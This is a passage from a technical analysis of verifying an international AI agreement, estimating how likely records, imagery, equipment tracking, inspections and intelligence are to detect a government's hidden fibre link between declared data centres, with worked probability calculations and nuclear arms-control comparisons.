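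Organisers can test whether an expert's ranges are trustworthy by asking calibration questions, whose answers they know and the expert doesn't. They might ask how many of a carrier's last 200 dark-fibre contracts named both ends of the route, or how many days a certain county took to answer its last 50 requests for permits. If a well-calibrated expert gives 90 per cent ranges for 20 questions, about 18 of the ranges should contain the right answer, and 12 or fewer would do so only about four times in 10,000. Five questions are too few, because even a well-calibrated expert would have three or fewer ranges containing the right answer about 8 per cent of the time.

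Suppose five experts put the chance that someone recognises a suspicious lease in the records at 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. The average is 0.5, the value already assumed for A and B. If the expert who said 0.9 did badly on the calibration questions, dropping that answer lowers the average to 0.4. Before averaging, the organisers should find out why the answers differ so much. The expert who said 0.9 might have assumed that every order names both sites, and so answered a different question. The organisers should also report the range of answers with the result. With the other factors unchanged, answers from 0.2 to 0.9 give a probability between 0.10 and 0.45 that records would reveal the lease.

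The order of averaging and multiplying also affects the result. Suppose one expert gives 0.2 for both collection and recognition, and another gives 0.8 for both. Averaging each factor across the experts and then multiplying gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Multiplying each expert's two numbers first gives 0.04 and 0.64, which average 0.34. The second method is better if the experts can estimate both factors, because it takes into account that the expert who gave a high number for one also gave a high number for the other.

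None of this shows whether the experts are right about hidden links. An expert can know a lot about carriers' paperwork, and score well on questions about it, without ever having seen a government try to falsify it.

### Hiding test links from the analysts

In a blind field test, one team would lease or install real links, with permission from the governments, carriers and site owners involved, and a separate group of analysts would try to find them.

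One version of the test might use 60 pairs of sites. Someone outside both teams picks 20 pairs at random for test links and keeps the list sealed. The other 40 are controls. Some should have harmless features that look suspicious, such as a new water main near the fence or a declared backup circuit, because testing against empty countryside would make false alarms look rarer than they are. The analysts aren't told how many links there are. They write down their rules for raising an alarm before they start, and every alarm counts, even if they later want to withdraw it.

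Leasing four 400 Gbit/s wavelengths for each of the 20 test links would cost about $3 million for a year at the Frankfurt–London price, excluding installation and local access. That is less than half the median price of digging one trench from A to B. Instead of digging test trenches, the analysts could search for cables that commercial builders are already burying and check their answers against the builders' records. Those builders aren't trying to hide their work, so the detection rate would be closer to an upper limit on the chance of finding a hidden trench than an estimate of it.

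The test should record where each search failed. If the analysts obtain useful records for 11 of the 20 leases and recognise 5 of those, the collection factor is 0.55 and the recognition factor is about 0.45. The overall result, 5 in 20, matches the original guess of 0.25, but each factor is now based on some evidence.

A test like this will probably overstate the verifier's chance of detecting a link. The analysts know there is something to find, so they may search harder than they would after five uneventful years of a real agreement. The test team also can't threaten a carrier's staff or order a permit office to remove a file, as a government hiding a link could. On the other hand, nobody has a reason to report a legal link, so the test provides very little evidence about how likely informants are to expose an illegal one.

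Inspections are simpler to test. The organisers could run an extra fibre into a working data centre and ask inspectors to trace a set of cables that includes it, then repeat this at other sites with other inspectors. A few weeks of such visits would provide the first real evidence for the 0.80 and 0.50 recognition figures.

### What ten successes prove

Suppose the inspectors find the hidden fibre in all ten trials. Their true miss rate could still be substantial. If it is *m*, the chance of ten successes in a row is (1 − m)^10. The largest miss rate that the result does not rule out at 95 per cent confidence is the one that would produce such a run only 5 per cent of the time:

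(1 − m)^10 = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

Inspectors who miss about one link in four would find every link in one in 20 such tests. The table gives the same limit for other results.

| Test links | Missed | Miss rate could be as high as | Detection rate is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 26% | 74% |
| 10 | 2 | 51% | 49% |
| 20 | 4 | 40% | 60% |
| 29 | 0 | 10% | 90% |
| 59 | 0 | 5% | 95% |
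| 100 | 20 | 28% | 72% |

Finding eight links out of ten is weak support for a detection rate of 80 per cent, because the true rate could still be below one half. A claim that the miss rate is under 10 per cent requires 29 trials with no misses, or 46 with one.

The same limits apply to false alarms. If the analysts raise no alarm about any of 20 controls, the false alarm probability could still be as high as 14 per cent. Among the 980 unlinked pairs imagined earlier, that would mean about 136 false alarms a year, rather than the 49 assumed in the example. Controls are easy to add because nobody has to build anything, and 59 controls with no false alarms would lower the limit to 5 per cent.

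These calculations account only for chance variation in the results. They assume that the trials are independent and resemble the real task. If all ten test leases go through the same carrier and one unusually skilled analyst reads the records, the tests provide closer to one trial's worth of evidence than ten.

A small test can improve the experts' estimate without replacing it. The organisers might treat the experts' 0.80 for inspectors as equivalent to eight successes in ten trials. If the inspectors then find six out of ten real test fibres, the combined estimate is 14 out of 20, or 0.70. Giving the experts' estimate the weight of ten trials is a judgement, and it would matter less with a larger test.

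### How secret nuclear facilities came to light

Unlike expert estimates and field tests, past cases involve governments that really were trying to hide something. The US National Academies' 2005 study *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* calls human sources the surest way to find a hidden store of weapons or material. It mentions Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who described Israel's weapons work, and senior defectors from Iraq and North Korea. Even the wartime Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union through people who worked on it.

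The time taken to discover secret nuclear sites varies a lot. An exile group revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, roughly two years after construction began. American, British and French leaders revealed a second plant, at Fordow, in September 2009, after Iran had been building it for perhaps three years. Israel bombed a reactor in eastern Syria in September 2007, about six years after work on it started. These are the dates when the sites were made public or attacked. Intelligence agencies may have known about them much earlier, so an analyst has to decide whether "discovery" means the first alarm or a confirmed detection.

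South Africa is even harder to classify because it revealed its nuclear weapons programme itself, but other governments had already suspected the programme for years. It built six weapons during the 1980s, began dismantling them in 1990 and announced both facts in 1993. According to the National Academies, the secret programme reportedly employed about 1,000 people in total and never more than 300 at a time.

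Those figures allow a rough check on the estimate for intelligence. If 150 to 300 people worked on the programme for ten years, that makes 1,500 to 3,000 person-years. If none of them gave it away, the method used for the ten trials puts the highest plausible chance of a leak at 0.1 to 0.2 per cent per person per year. The figures assumed for A and B imply higher rates, 0.36 per cent for someone who knows about the trench and 1.1 per cent for someone at the carrier. Some difference is to be expected, because a weapons programme can choose its staff and a carrier's technicians are outsiders. Nobody can be sure, either, that no South African talked to a foreign agency. Even so, the comparison suggests that the intelligence figures for A and B may be too high.

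The nuclear cases probably overstate the chance of finding a link for other reasons too. The National Academies estimated that even a state with nuclear experience would need at least several hundred people for a secret production programme, whereas a lease involves 10 to 40 outsiders. Nuclear work also releases physical traces into the air, which light in a buried fibre does not. An IAEA study found that air samplers could detect krypton-85, a radioactive gas, more than 100 km downwind of a small plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel.

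Accounting records can also be too imprecise to reveal a hidden link. The United States officially estimates that it has produced or acquired 2.8 tons, or 2.5 per cent, more plutonium than it can account for. A 2.5 per cent error in counting the 48,000 optical modules at A and B would be 1,200 modules, and the hidden link needs four. The National Academies also calculate that if a country has 100 tons of material and the verifier's estimate is accurate to within 2 tons, hiding 0.4 tons has a 94 per cent chance of escaping statistical detection.

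### The cases that nobody found

A list of discovered facilities leaves out the ones that stayed secret, which makes secrets look shorter-lived than they are. Suppose 100 hidden facilities start in the same year and each has a 10 per cent chance of discovery every year, so that the average facility stays hidden for ten years. After ten years, about 65 have been found, on average in their fifth year, and about 35 are still running in secret. A historian who saw only the list of discovered facilities would conclude that the typical secret lasts less than five years and that verifiers always find hidden facilities eventually.

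Chip smuggling into China shows how much can be missing from the public record. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, less than half of Epoch AI's median estimate of the true total.

Analysts can reduce the problem by including programmes that came to light for reasons unrelated to verification, such as a war, a change of government or a voluntary confession. Examples include South Africa's programme and Iraq's before 1991. These cases are valuable because their discovery did not depend on the verifier's skill, but there are far too few of them to calculate a percentage.

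### An estimate for hidden chips

The closest recent estimate for AI is about chips rather than links. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published by Larsen, Dean and colleagues in July 2026, describes an agreement in which the United States and China bring almost all AI chips into monitored data centres. A supplement estimates how many chips China could hold back. According to a reader who quotes it in the comments on the follow-up post *Plan A*, a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power (an 80 per cent interval) without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation". The reader gives the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

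The range describes the judgement of a small team. Larsen (2026) writes in *Plan A* that the team's members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain, and that further work could improve the analysis considerably. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who contributed some text to the scenario, reports only that the two countries could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips, leaving 1.5 per cent hidden. This is slightly above the top of the quoted range, and someone who read only this version would not know how wide the range was.

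The comments also show why a question's wording matters. One reply says that the 1.5 million is the figure "before accounting for detection", but the first reader objects that the supplement already specifies a diversion without unambiguous evidence, which sounds as if the figure includes detection. "Unambiguous evidence" would also mean a confirmed detection, so a project could set off several alarms and still stay within the estimate.

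Koopmanschap and Barten get a similar order of magnitude by subtraction. They use the number of chips that researchers probably can't trace to an owner, about a million, as a rough limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. They think the real limit depends on what intelligence agencies can achieve by combining their methods, which they call "hard to estimate from public information".

Neither approach works for the link between A and B. All 24,000 of their chips are declared, so they would fall within the 98.5 per cent. Subtracting the known connections from a world total doesn't work either, because nobody keeps such a total, whereas the handful of factories that make chips can count them.

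## Combining the estimates into one probability

Each of the five sources has an estimated chance of raising an alarm about A and B, but a verifier mostly wants to know the chance that at least one source will. This combined probability depends on which sources are included. In *Systems Approach to Arms Control Verification*, Allen, Dreicer and colleagues (2015) describe an exercise in which specialists looked for ways to cheat on an imaginary treaty that allowed two states 500 deployed warheads each. They conclude that nobody could calculate a cumulative detection probability in advance, because the permitted verification measures had not been settled. The example avoids this problem by fixing the five sources and a period of twelve months from the first physical work.

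### If the sources fail independently

The simplest calculation assumes that a miss by one source makes a miss by another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all five miss is then the product of the five separate miss probabilities, and the total is whatever remains:

total alarm probability = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

For leased carrier capacity, the chance that every source misses the link is 0.75 × 1 × 0.90 × 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.405, so the chance that at least one detects it is 59.5 per cent. The same formula gives 74.5 per cent for existing conduit or dark fibre and 94.1 per cent for a new trench. These totals look reassuring, given that no single source has more than a 60 per cent chance of detecting the link.

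Inspectors can sometimes make the independence assumption true by choosing what to inspect at random. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) considers inspections of satellites that might carry nuclear warheads. If inspectors examine a random tenth of the satellites and recognise a warhead 90 per cent of the time, a violator with five warheads in orbit has a 37 per cent chance of discovery, close to 1 − 0.91^5. But random selection does not make recognition errors independent. If those errors were independent, inspectors who examined all five warheads would miss every one with a probability of 0.1^5, or one in 100,000. If the 10 per cent error rate instead reflected a one in ten chance that the violator had a shield that always works, they would miss all five 10 per cent of the time.

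### Why the sources tend to fail together

Three of the four sources that might detect a lease depend on the carrier's honesty, which is not random. The carrier normally holds the lease record, an inspector may need its circuit details to recognise the lease, and the people most likely to talk to an intelligence agency work for the carrier. A government that controls the carrier can therefore weaken all three sources. A leak from the verifier's staff could do similar damage by revealing which entries the inspectors will visit and which records the analysts have requested. A skilled concealment team will probably be good at several things, such as splitting orders, buying second-hand transceivers and keeping technicians ignorant.

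Engineers call this a common-cause failure. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of a fire that disables several safety systems meant to back each other up, and notes that such failures often matter more in practice than random breakdowns. The verifier's detection methods can fail together too. If the same six analysts read the permits, the satellite images and the intelligence reports, a crisis elsewhere could distract them from all three.

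Several proposals for AI verification rely on layers backing each other up. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) compares combined methods to slices of Swiss cheese, with the strengths of one covering the holes in another. Koopmanschap and Barten say, more carefully, that combining methods raises the chance of detection if the methods are independent. Baker and colleagues describe their six layers as "largely independent", which seems doubtful for the three that rely on people. They say whistleblower programmes depend on the number and loyalty of the accomplices, and interviews on whether the accomplices can lie undetected. A small, loyal team would defeat both, and would probably also be hard for an intelligence agency to penetrate.

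Suppose each of the six layers had a 50 per cent chance of exposing a violation. If all six were independent, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 98 per cent. If the three personnel layers always succeeded or failed together, the chance would be 94 per cent. The difference is larger without the hardware layers, which don't work at present. The three personnel layers alone would have an 87.5 per cent chance if they were independent, but only 50 per cent if they always succeeded or failed together.

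Evading one source of evidence can also make a link more exposed to another. For example, a violator who splits a lease between two carriers makes the records harder to read but lets more people know about the arrangement. The independence formula would then understate the total probability of detection. This is probably less common than sources failing together, because a competent violator looks for measures that help against every source.

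### Limits that need no assumption

An analyst who doesn't know how the sources depend on one another can still bound the overall probability of detection. It is at least the probability for the best single source, because any link that source detects counts as detected. It is at most the sum of the probabilities for all the sources, and it equals that sum only if no two sources ever detect the same link. For leased capacity, the largest single probability is 0.25 and the sum is 0.25 + 0 + 0.10 + 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.80, so the overall probability is between 0.25 and 0.80.

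Maurice Fréchet proved in 1935 that nobody can narrow these limits without information about dependence, as Ferson and colleagues explain. For the other two routes, the limits are almost useless because they are so wide, at 60 to 100 per cent for a trench and 40 to 100 per cent for existing conduit or dark fibre. The upper limit is 100 per cent in both cases because the estimates add up to more than 1.

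Knowing only the direction of the dependence narrows the range considerably. If misses by some sources never make a miss by the next one less likely, the chance of detection is highest when the sources are independent. This assumption lowers the upper limit for the lease from 80 to 59.5 per cent and leaves the lower limit at 25 per cent.

One way to narrow this further is to ask experts how the sources would perform against a good concealment effort and against a bad one. Most people will find this easier than estimating a correlation between each pair of sources. Ferson and colleagues also warn that some correlations between −1 and 1 are impossible when two events have different probabilities. In the example, records catch 25 per cent of leases and equipment tracking catches 10 per cent. Even if records caught every lease that equipment tracking caught, the correlation would be only 0.58.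 An expert who said "about 0.9" would probably not realise that this was impossible.

### Concealment that is well run or poorly run

The example therefore assumes that the violator is equally likely to run its concealment well or poorly. Each source has a different chance of raising an alarm in each case, and within a case the sources are independent. The inputs are illustrative, like the single figures they replace, and would need the same support from experts and field tests. In each cell, the first number is for well-run concealment and the second is for poorly run concealment.

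| Source | New trench | Existing conduit or dark fibre | Leased carrier capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 0.30 / 0.70 | 0.05 / 0.35 | 0.05 / 0.45 |
| Imagery | 0.40 / 0.80 | 0.02 / 0.08 | 0 / 0 |
| Equipment tracking | 0.15 / 0.45 | 0.15 / 0.45 | 0.05 / 0.15 |
| Inspections | 0.20 / 0.60 | 0.20 / 0.60 | 0.10 / 0.40 |
| Intelligence | 0.15 / 0.45 | 0.10 / 0.30 | 0.10 / 0.30 |

Each pair averages to the original figure for that source, so only the dependence between sources has changed. Records, for example, still reveal 25 per cent of leases overall, but they reveal nine times as many of the poorly hidden ones as of the well-hidden ones.

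For the lease, we take the sources one at a time and multiply the chance that none has raised an alarm so far by the chance that the next one misses too.

| Source | Alarm if well run | No alarm so far | Alarm if poorly run | No alarm so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 0.05 | 0.950 | 0.45 | 0.550 |
| Imagery | 0 | 0.950 | 0 | 0.550 |
| Equipment tracking | 0.05 | 0.903 | 0.15 | 0.468 |
| Inspections | 0.10 | 0.812 | 0.40 | 0.281 |
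| Intelligence | 0.10 | 0.731 | 0.30 | 0.196 |

A well-hidden lease therefore has a 26.9 per cent chance of raising an alarm within the year, and a poorly hidden one 80.4 per cent. The average is 53.6 per cent. An analyst has to multiply within each state before averaging, because averaging the inputs first gives the same 59.5 per cent as assuming independence.

| Total alarm probability | New trench | Existing conduit or dark fibre | Leased carrier capacity |
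|---|---|---|---|
| Sources independent | 94.1% | 74.5% | 59.5% |
| Concealment well run | 75.7% | 43.0% | 26.9% |
| Concealment poorly run | 99.3% | 90.8% | 80.4% |
| Two states, equally likely | 87.5% | 66.9% | 53.6% |

Allowing for dependence lowers the overall totals by only 6 to 8 percentage points. The difference between well-hidden and badly hidden links matters more, because each total now averages two very different cases. The verifier would miss nearly three in four well-hidden leases, and a government that is serious about cheating will try hard to hide its lease well. If 80 per cent of violators hid their links well, the total for a lease would be 37.6 per cent. A well-hidden trench has a 75.7 per cent chance of raising an alarm, which is still slightly lower than the chance for a badly hidden lease.

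The totals also depend on how much the chance of detection differs between well-run and poorly run concealment, which nobody has measured. Suppose each source had no chance of detecting the link if concealment were well run, and twice its original chance if it were poorly run. Each source's average chance would stay the same, but the total for a lease would fall to 44 per cent.

Independence within each state is also an assumption, which the earlier limits can be used to test. The total must lie between 10 and 30 per cent for a well-hidden lease, and between 45 and 100 per cent for a poorly hidden one. Averaging the lower limits and then the upper limits gives a range of 27.5 to 65 per cent. An analyst who trusts the two-state inputs can therefore get a considerably narrower range than 25 to 80 per cent without knowing anything about the remaining dependence.

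### Drawing the causes as a network

The two-state model is a very small Bayesian network, which is a diagram with arrows from causes to their effects and a table for each item that gives its probability for every combination of its direct causes. Here, arrows run from a single cause, the quality of the concealment, to the five sources. With this structure, an analyst needs only 11 numbers, one for the quality of the concealment and two for each source, instead of the 63 otherwise needed to describe every combination of six yes-or-no items.

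The network also shows how one result changes the chances of the others. Suppose a leased link exists and the search of the records raises no alarm. The probability that the link is well hidden rises to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.55), or 63 per cent, and the chance that an inspection will find it falls from 25 to 21 per cent. If equipment tracking and intelligence also fail to find the link, the inspection's chance falls to 19 per cent. An alarm from the records would instead raise that chance to 37 per cent, because 90 per cent of such alarms come from poorly hidden leases.

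*Dynamic Agent Based Modeling Using Bayesian Framework* (Elmore, 2014) uses networks in a similar way to simulate countries that seek nuclear weapons and the agencies that try to stop them. The networks link the knowledge, equipment and materials that each method of making a weapon requires. An agency uses what it learns about one of these to decide where to direct its limited effort among the others.

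A fuller network for A and B would add causes. "The carrier lies for the government" would have arrows to records, inspections and intelligence. "The violator knows the inspection plan" would have an arrow to inspections alone, and "the analysts are overloaded" would have arrows to nearly everything. The concealment route would sit above all of them. Each addition would make the diagram more realistic, but experts would have to estimate more probabilities, which they may have no basis for. For example, if inspections had three yes-or-no causes, an expert would have to supply eight probabilities for that source.

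Researchers in nuclear arms control face the same shortage of data. *An in-depth case study* (Beaumont, Day and colleagues) presents a network for an inspection that uses an information barrier, an instrument that checks whether an object is a warhead without revealing its design. The host country might tamper with these instruments. In the version in *Constrained Bayesian Networks* (2017), the inspectors measure with some instruments from a common pool and take others away to examine for tampering. An instrument they take apart cannot also measure a warhead, so the model has to track how many remain for each purpose. Tampering is a common cause in this network because it can corrupt the measurements and also show up in the examination.

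In *Evaluating Arms Control Treaty Monitoring System Confidence*, Huckett, Irvahn and colleagues (2024) developed a Bayesian framework for quantifying confidence in ordinary inspections, where inspectors count the items that a treaty limits. Counting these items, like inspecting declared nuclear sites, is easier than searching for something that the owner denies having.

### Clues too weak to raise an alarm

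The estimates so far treat each source as either raising an alarm or not, but much of what analysts see lies in between. A records search might turn up an unfamiliar customer's lease that ends at an exchange near site A. A supplier might report a few more transceivers than the site seems to need. An engineer might mention a "new interconnect" on the telephone. None of these alone would justify an alarm, but all three together might.

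Suppose each of three kinds of clue appears for 30 per cent of pairs with a hidden link and 10 per cent of pairs without one. A single clue then has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the clues are independent, all three appear for 2.7 per cent of linked pairs and 0.1 per cent of unlinked pairs, a ratio of 27. This is stronger evidence than the single alarm in the earlier example, which had a ratio of 16. It would raise a prior probability of 2 per cent to about 36 per cent. A rule that raised an alarm whenever at least two of the three clues appeared would catch 21.6 per cent of linked pairs, but it would also raise false alarms for about 2.8 per cent of unlinked pairs.

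Such a rule could add detections that the formula for single-source alarms leaves out. A clue can also be useful without triggering an alarm if it helps the verifier decide where to look next. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) argues that even a weak lie detector result could be a reason to investigate further, although scientists have not shown lie detectors to be reliable for screening people.

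Dependence among the clues lowers the chance of seeing at least one but raises the chance of seeing several, which can strengthen the combined evidence. If half of linked pairs are carelessly concealed, and each clue appears for 50 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the carefully concealed pairs, each clue still appears for 30 per cent of linked pairs overall. All three appear together for 6.3 per cent of linked pairs, compared with 2.7 per cent if the clues were independent, so the combined ratio rises from 27 to 63.

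Clues from unlinked pairs can also share a cause, and this distorts the estimate much more. If 1 per cent of unlinked pairs have a permitted backup circuit that always produces all three clues, the combination appears for about 1.1 per cent of unlinked pairs instead of 0.1, and the ratio falls from 63 to about 6. An analyst should therefore look for a single innocent explanation for all the clues before multiplying any ratios.

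### One report that arrives twice

Double counting is an extreme form of dependence. Suppose a carrier's records raise an alarm about A and B with a likelihood ratio of 16. A friendly intelligence agency then reports, without naming its source, that somebody has leased a suspicious circuit between the two sites. If the analyst treats this as separate evidence of the same strength, the combined ratio is 256, and a prior of 2 per cent becomes a posterior of 84 per cent. But if the agency's report came from the same order form that raised the carrier alarm, it adds nothing and the posterior is still about 25 per cent.

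For each new item, the analyst should work out a likelihood ratio given everything already in the file. Once the order form is in the file, a second report that only copies it would have reached the agency whether or not the link exists, so that report's ratio is 1. In a Bayesian network, the order form would be a single node with arrows to both reports, and the calculation would not count it twice.

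Before anyone gives an item a weight, the verifier needs to record where it came from, who saw the original and when. Agencies often refuse to share these details. The verifier can then calculate the posterior both ways and report that it is 25 per cent if the two reports share an origin and 84 per cent if they don't. The gap between these figures shows the agency why it would be worth disclosing whether the reports share an origin.

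In the example, each source's estimate is the chance that it raises an alarm without a tip from another source, which avoids one form of double counting. If inspectors find the link only because an informant told them which entry to examine, the detection counts toward the informant estimate and should not raise the inspection estimate.

### An alternative to ordinary probabilities

Some analysts prefer Dempster–Shafer theory, which lets them leave part of the evidence uncommitted. An odd lease might give 0.3 support to "there is a link", none to "there is no link", and the remaining 0.7 to "could be either". Belief is the support for a link, which is 0.3. Plausibility is 1 minus the support against a link, which gives 1. The gap between them represents ignorance, which a single probability of 0.3 would not show.

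Dependence between items of evidence is still a problem when ignorance is represented explicitly. Under the original combination rule in Dempster-Shafer theory, a second item with 0.2 support raises belief in the link from 0.3 to 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44, which is the independence formula again. Sentz and Ferson (2002) point out in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory* that the rule assumes independent sources and that combining an item with itself changes the result. For example, entering the same odd lease twice would raise belief from 0.3 to 0.51.

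The rule can also go badly wrong when sources conflict. Sentz and Ferson repeat an example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. One doctor is 99 per cent sure that a patient has meningitis, another is 99 per cent sure that it is concussion, and each allows a 1 per cent chance of a brain tumour. The rule discards everything on which they disagree, which makes the tumour certain. Later versions handle this better. Ron Yager's version assigns the conflict to "don't know", which leaves the tumour with a support of 0.0001. Another approach weights each source by its reliability before combining them.

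Ordinary probabilities with ranges are probably the better choice for A and B. A field test can measure how often a source raises an alarm with and without a link, but it is hard to see what test would show that 0.7 was the right amount to leave uncommitted.

### Carrying the ranges through

A total of 53.6 per cent looks much more precise than its inputs. Beaumont, Evans and colleagues argue in *Confidence analysis for nuclear arms control* that where data are scarce, the parties to an agreement need a way to judge how far they can trust a calculated degree of belief. The obvious first step is to replace each input with a range and see how much the total changes.

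The five imagined experts gave a range of 0.10 to 0.45 for the chance that records would reveal the lease. Suppose the range is 0.10 to 0.40 for inspections, 0.05 to 0.35 for intelligence and 0.05 to 0.15 for equipment tracking, and the chance of well-run concealment is between 20 and 80 per cent. When a source's figure changes, its chances of detecting well-hidden and poorly hidden leases change in proportion. If the figure for records is 0.45, for example, those chances are 9 and 81 per cent.

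The total probability of detection is 17 per cent with every input at its worst value for the verifier and 86 per cent with every input at its best. This range is safe but wider than the analyst's knowledge justifies, because all five estimates are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction by the largest possible amount.

The chance that at least one of two independent sources raises an alarm is *a* + *b* − *ab*, where *a* and *b* are their separate chances. If an analyst puts the ranges for records and inspections into this formula and works out each term separately, the result is 0.02 to 0.84. This range is too wide because the calculation can use a low value of *a* in one term and a high value in another. Ferson and colleagues recommend rewriting the formula as 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), in which each input appears only once. This gives the correct range, 0.19 to 0.67.

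A simulation gives a more realistic spread. It picks a random value for each input from its range, calculates the total, and repeats this many thousands of times. If every value in a range is equally likely, the average total for the lease is about 55 per cent, slightly above 53.6 because the midpoint of the range for records is 0.275 rather than 0.25. About nine in ten totals fall between 37 and 74 per cent.

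The simulation also treats the inputs as independent, because it picks each one separately. If one optimistic expert supplied all the numbers, they may all be too high, and the true spread would be closer to the 17 to 86 per cent range given by the extreme cases. With several experts, the simulation can pick one expert at a time and use all of that person's answers.

A simulation is also worth checking against a case with a known answer before using its results. *Stochastic Approaches for Calculating and Aggregating Detection Probabilities for Nuclear Material Diversion* describes a simulation of IAEA inspections that its developers first compared with the agency's existing formulas. They then varied the assumptions, including the shape of the measurement-error distribution, to see how the detection probabilities changed. For A and B, the first check is that the simulation returns 53.6 per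 cent when every range is reduced to a single value.

### The input that moves the answer most

Ferson and Tucker (2006), in *Sensitivity in risk analyses with uncertain numbers*, define sensitivity analysis as the study of how changes in a model's inputs influence its results. The simplest version moves one input from the bottom of its range to the top and leaves the others at their original values. For the lease, this gives:

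| Input | Range | Total at the low end | Total at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that concealment is well run | 0.20–0.80 | 69.7% | 37.6% |
| Records | 0.10–0.45 | 47.7% | 61.6% |
| Inspections | 0.10–0.40 | 47.3% | 60.0% |
| Intelligence | 0.05–0.35 | 47.4% | 59.8% |
| Equipment tracking | 0.05–0.15 | 51.8% | 55.5% |

The quality of the concealment matters more than twice as much as any source. If the analyst knew that exactly half of violators ran their concealment well, nine in ten simulated totals would fall between about 43 and 64 per cent, instead of 37 and 74. Field tests can do less to pin down this input than any other, because the test team decides how carefully to hide its links.

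The ranking depends partly on the widths of the ranges, which are themselves guesses. Elasticity, the percentage change in the result for a 1 per cent change in an input, does not depend on those widths. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) uses it in a model of secret nuclear programmes to show how strongly the risk of an undiscovered programme responds to an index of the verifier's advantage. For the lease, the elasticity is about 0.20 for inspections and 0.19 for records, so the result is slightly more sensitive to inspections. Records change the total more in the table only because the experts disagreed more about them. Elasticity describes the effect of a small improvement in a source, while the table shows which uncertainty matters most at present.

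The estimated chance of detecting a trench is less sensitive to an error in any one input because several fairly good sources cover it. If the estimate for imagery were 0.20 instead of 0.60, the total would fall only from 87.5 to 81.1 per cent. A lease has no comparable set of backup sources. Adding sources would help, but each would also produce false alarms. A second year of searching would add less to the chance of detection than the first.

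## Reading an alarm, and reading silence

Suppose a verifier watches 500 pairs of declared sites, and exactly one pair has a hidden link, over leased carrier capacity. Within a year, that link has a 53.6 per cent chance of raising an alarm, and each of the other 499 pairs has a 5 per cent chance of raising a false one, the illustrative figure used earlier. The verifier should therefore expect about 25 false alarms and 0.54 true ones a year, so only about 2 per cent of its alarms will be true, and in nearly half of all years none will be.

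The likelihood ratio gives the same answer. It is 53.6 ÷ 5, or 10.7, and the prior odds are 1:499, so

posterior odds = (1 ÷ 499) × 10.7 ≈ 1 ÷ 47

which is a probability of 2.1 per cent. When 20 pairs in 1,000 had links, about one alarm in four was right. The ratio here is somewhat lower (10.7 instead of 16), but the main difference is that links are ten times rarer.

The verifier should start with pairs of sites for which the records and an inspection both raise an alarm in the same year. For a lease, the chance of this is about 9 per cent. If it happens to only one unlinked pair in 1,000, the likelihood ratio is about 93 and the posterior probability of a link is about 16 per cent.

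O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, shows that a better verification system can make each alarm less reliable. In his model, one government decides whether to cheat and another decides whether to accuse it. The original test flags 30 per cent of violations and 20 per cent of innocent cases, while an improved test flags 76 and 10 per cent. The improved test deters cheating, whose probability falls from 53 to 12 per cent. After an alarm, the chance of a violation is therefore 50 per cent, compared with 63 per cent under the original test. When there is no alarm, the chance is 3 per cent instead of 50. O'Neill invented the payoffs, so the example shows only that this can happen. Still, if most of a verifier's alarms are false, the reason may be that violations are rare.

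### From an alarm to a confirmed detection

A verifier can follow up 25 alarms a year if it clears most of them with little effort. It might start by rechecking the records, since a clerk may have mistyped an address or two companies may have similar names. NTI's *Signals in the Noise* describes a project that searched trade data for signs of illicit nuclear deals. Software reduced more than four million records to 50 leads, which people then had to review. Over two years, at least ten of the entities the project identified ended up on an American export control list.

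Next, the verifier can ask the operator, who may produce a contract for a permitted backup circuit. But asking also warns a guilty operator, who can cancel the lease and reset the switches within hours. The verifier should therefore get copies of the carrier's records before it asks.

Satellite images can help check an operator's explanation for a leased wavelength, though they cannot show the wavelength itself. If the operator says the circuit serves a new storage building, the images should show one. Fresh images of the route could be much more useful for checking a suspected trench.

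The last step is a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site chosen because of a suspicion. The table shows how many of one year's expected alarms remain after each of the four steps. The survival rates are illustrative.

| Step | True alarms that survive | False alarms that survive | True alarms left | False alarms left | Chance that an alarm is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before follow-up | – | – | 0.54 | 25 | 2% |
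| Recheck records | 97% | 40% | 0.52 | 10 | 5% |
| Ask the operator | 97% | 50% | 0.50 | 5 | 9% |
| Task imagery | 100% | 80% | 0.50 | 4 | 11% |
| Challenge inspection | 85% | 1% | 0.43 | 0.04 | 91% |

Follow-up confirms about 80 per cent of true alarms, so the chance of a confirmed detection for a lease is 0.536 × 0.80, or 42.9 per cent. This counts every alarm raised within the twelve months, even if the follow-up finishes later. The figure is probably slightly too high for well-hidden leases, because a team that hides a lease well will also have better answers ready for the follow-up. According to O'Neill, American intelligence in 1979 used the term "low confidence" for detection probabilities between 10 and 50 per cent.

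Even after three rounds of checks, about eight in nine challenge inspections would go to innocent sites. Governments resent these inspections, and the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues allows at most 20 a year in any one party's territory. If all 500 pairs were in one country, inspecting after every alarm would exceed that limit, but the four or five inspections still needed after the three rounds of checks would be well within it.

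The draft also requires its Executive Council to approve each inspection by consensus, so a single member could block one. Older treaties are less demanding. The National Academies explain that an inspection under the nuclear test ban needs votes from 30 of the 51 members of its executive body, while one under the Chemical Weapons Convention goes ahead unless enough parties object. It would be hard to reach consensus on a case with an 11 per cent chance of being right, even if that chance fully justified a visit.

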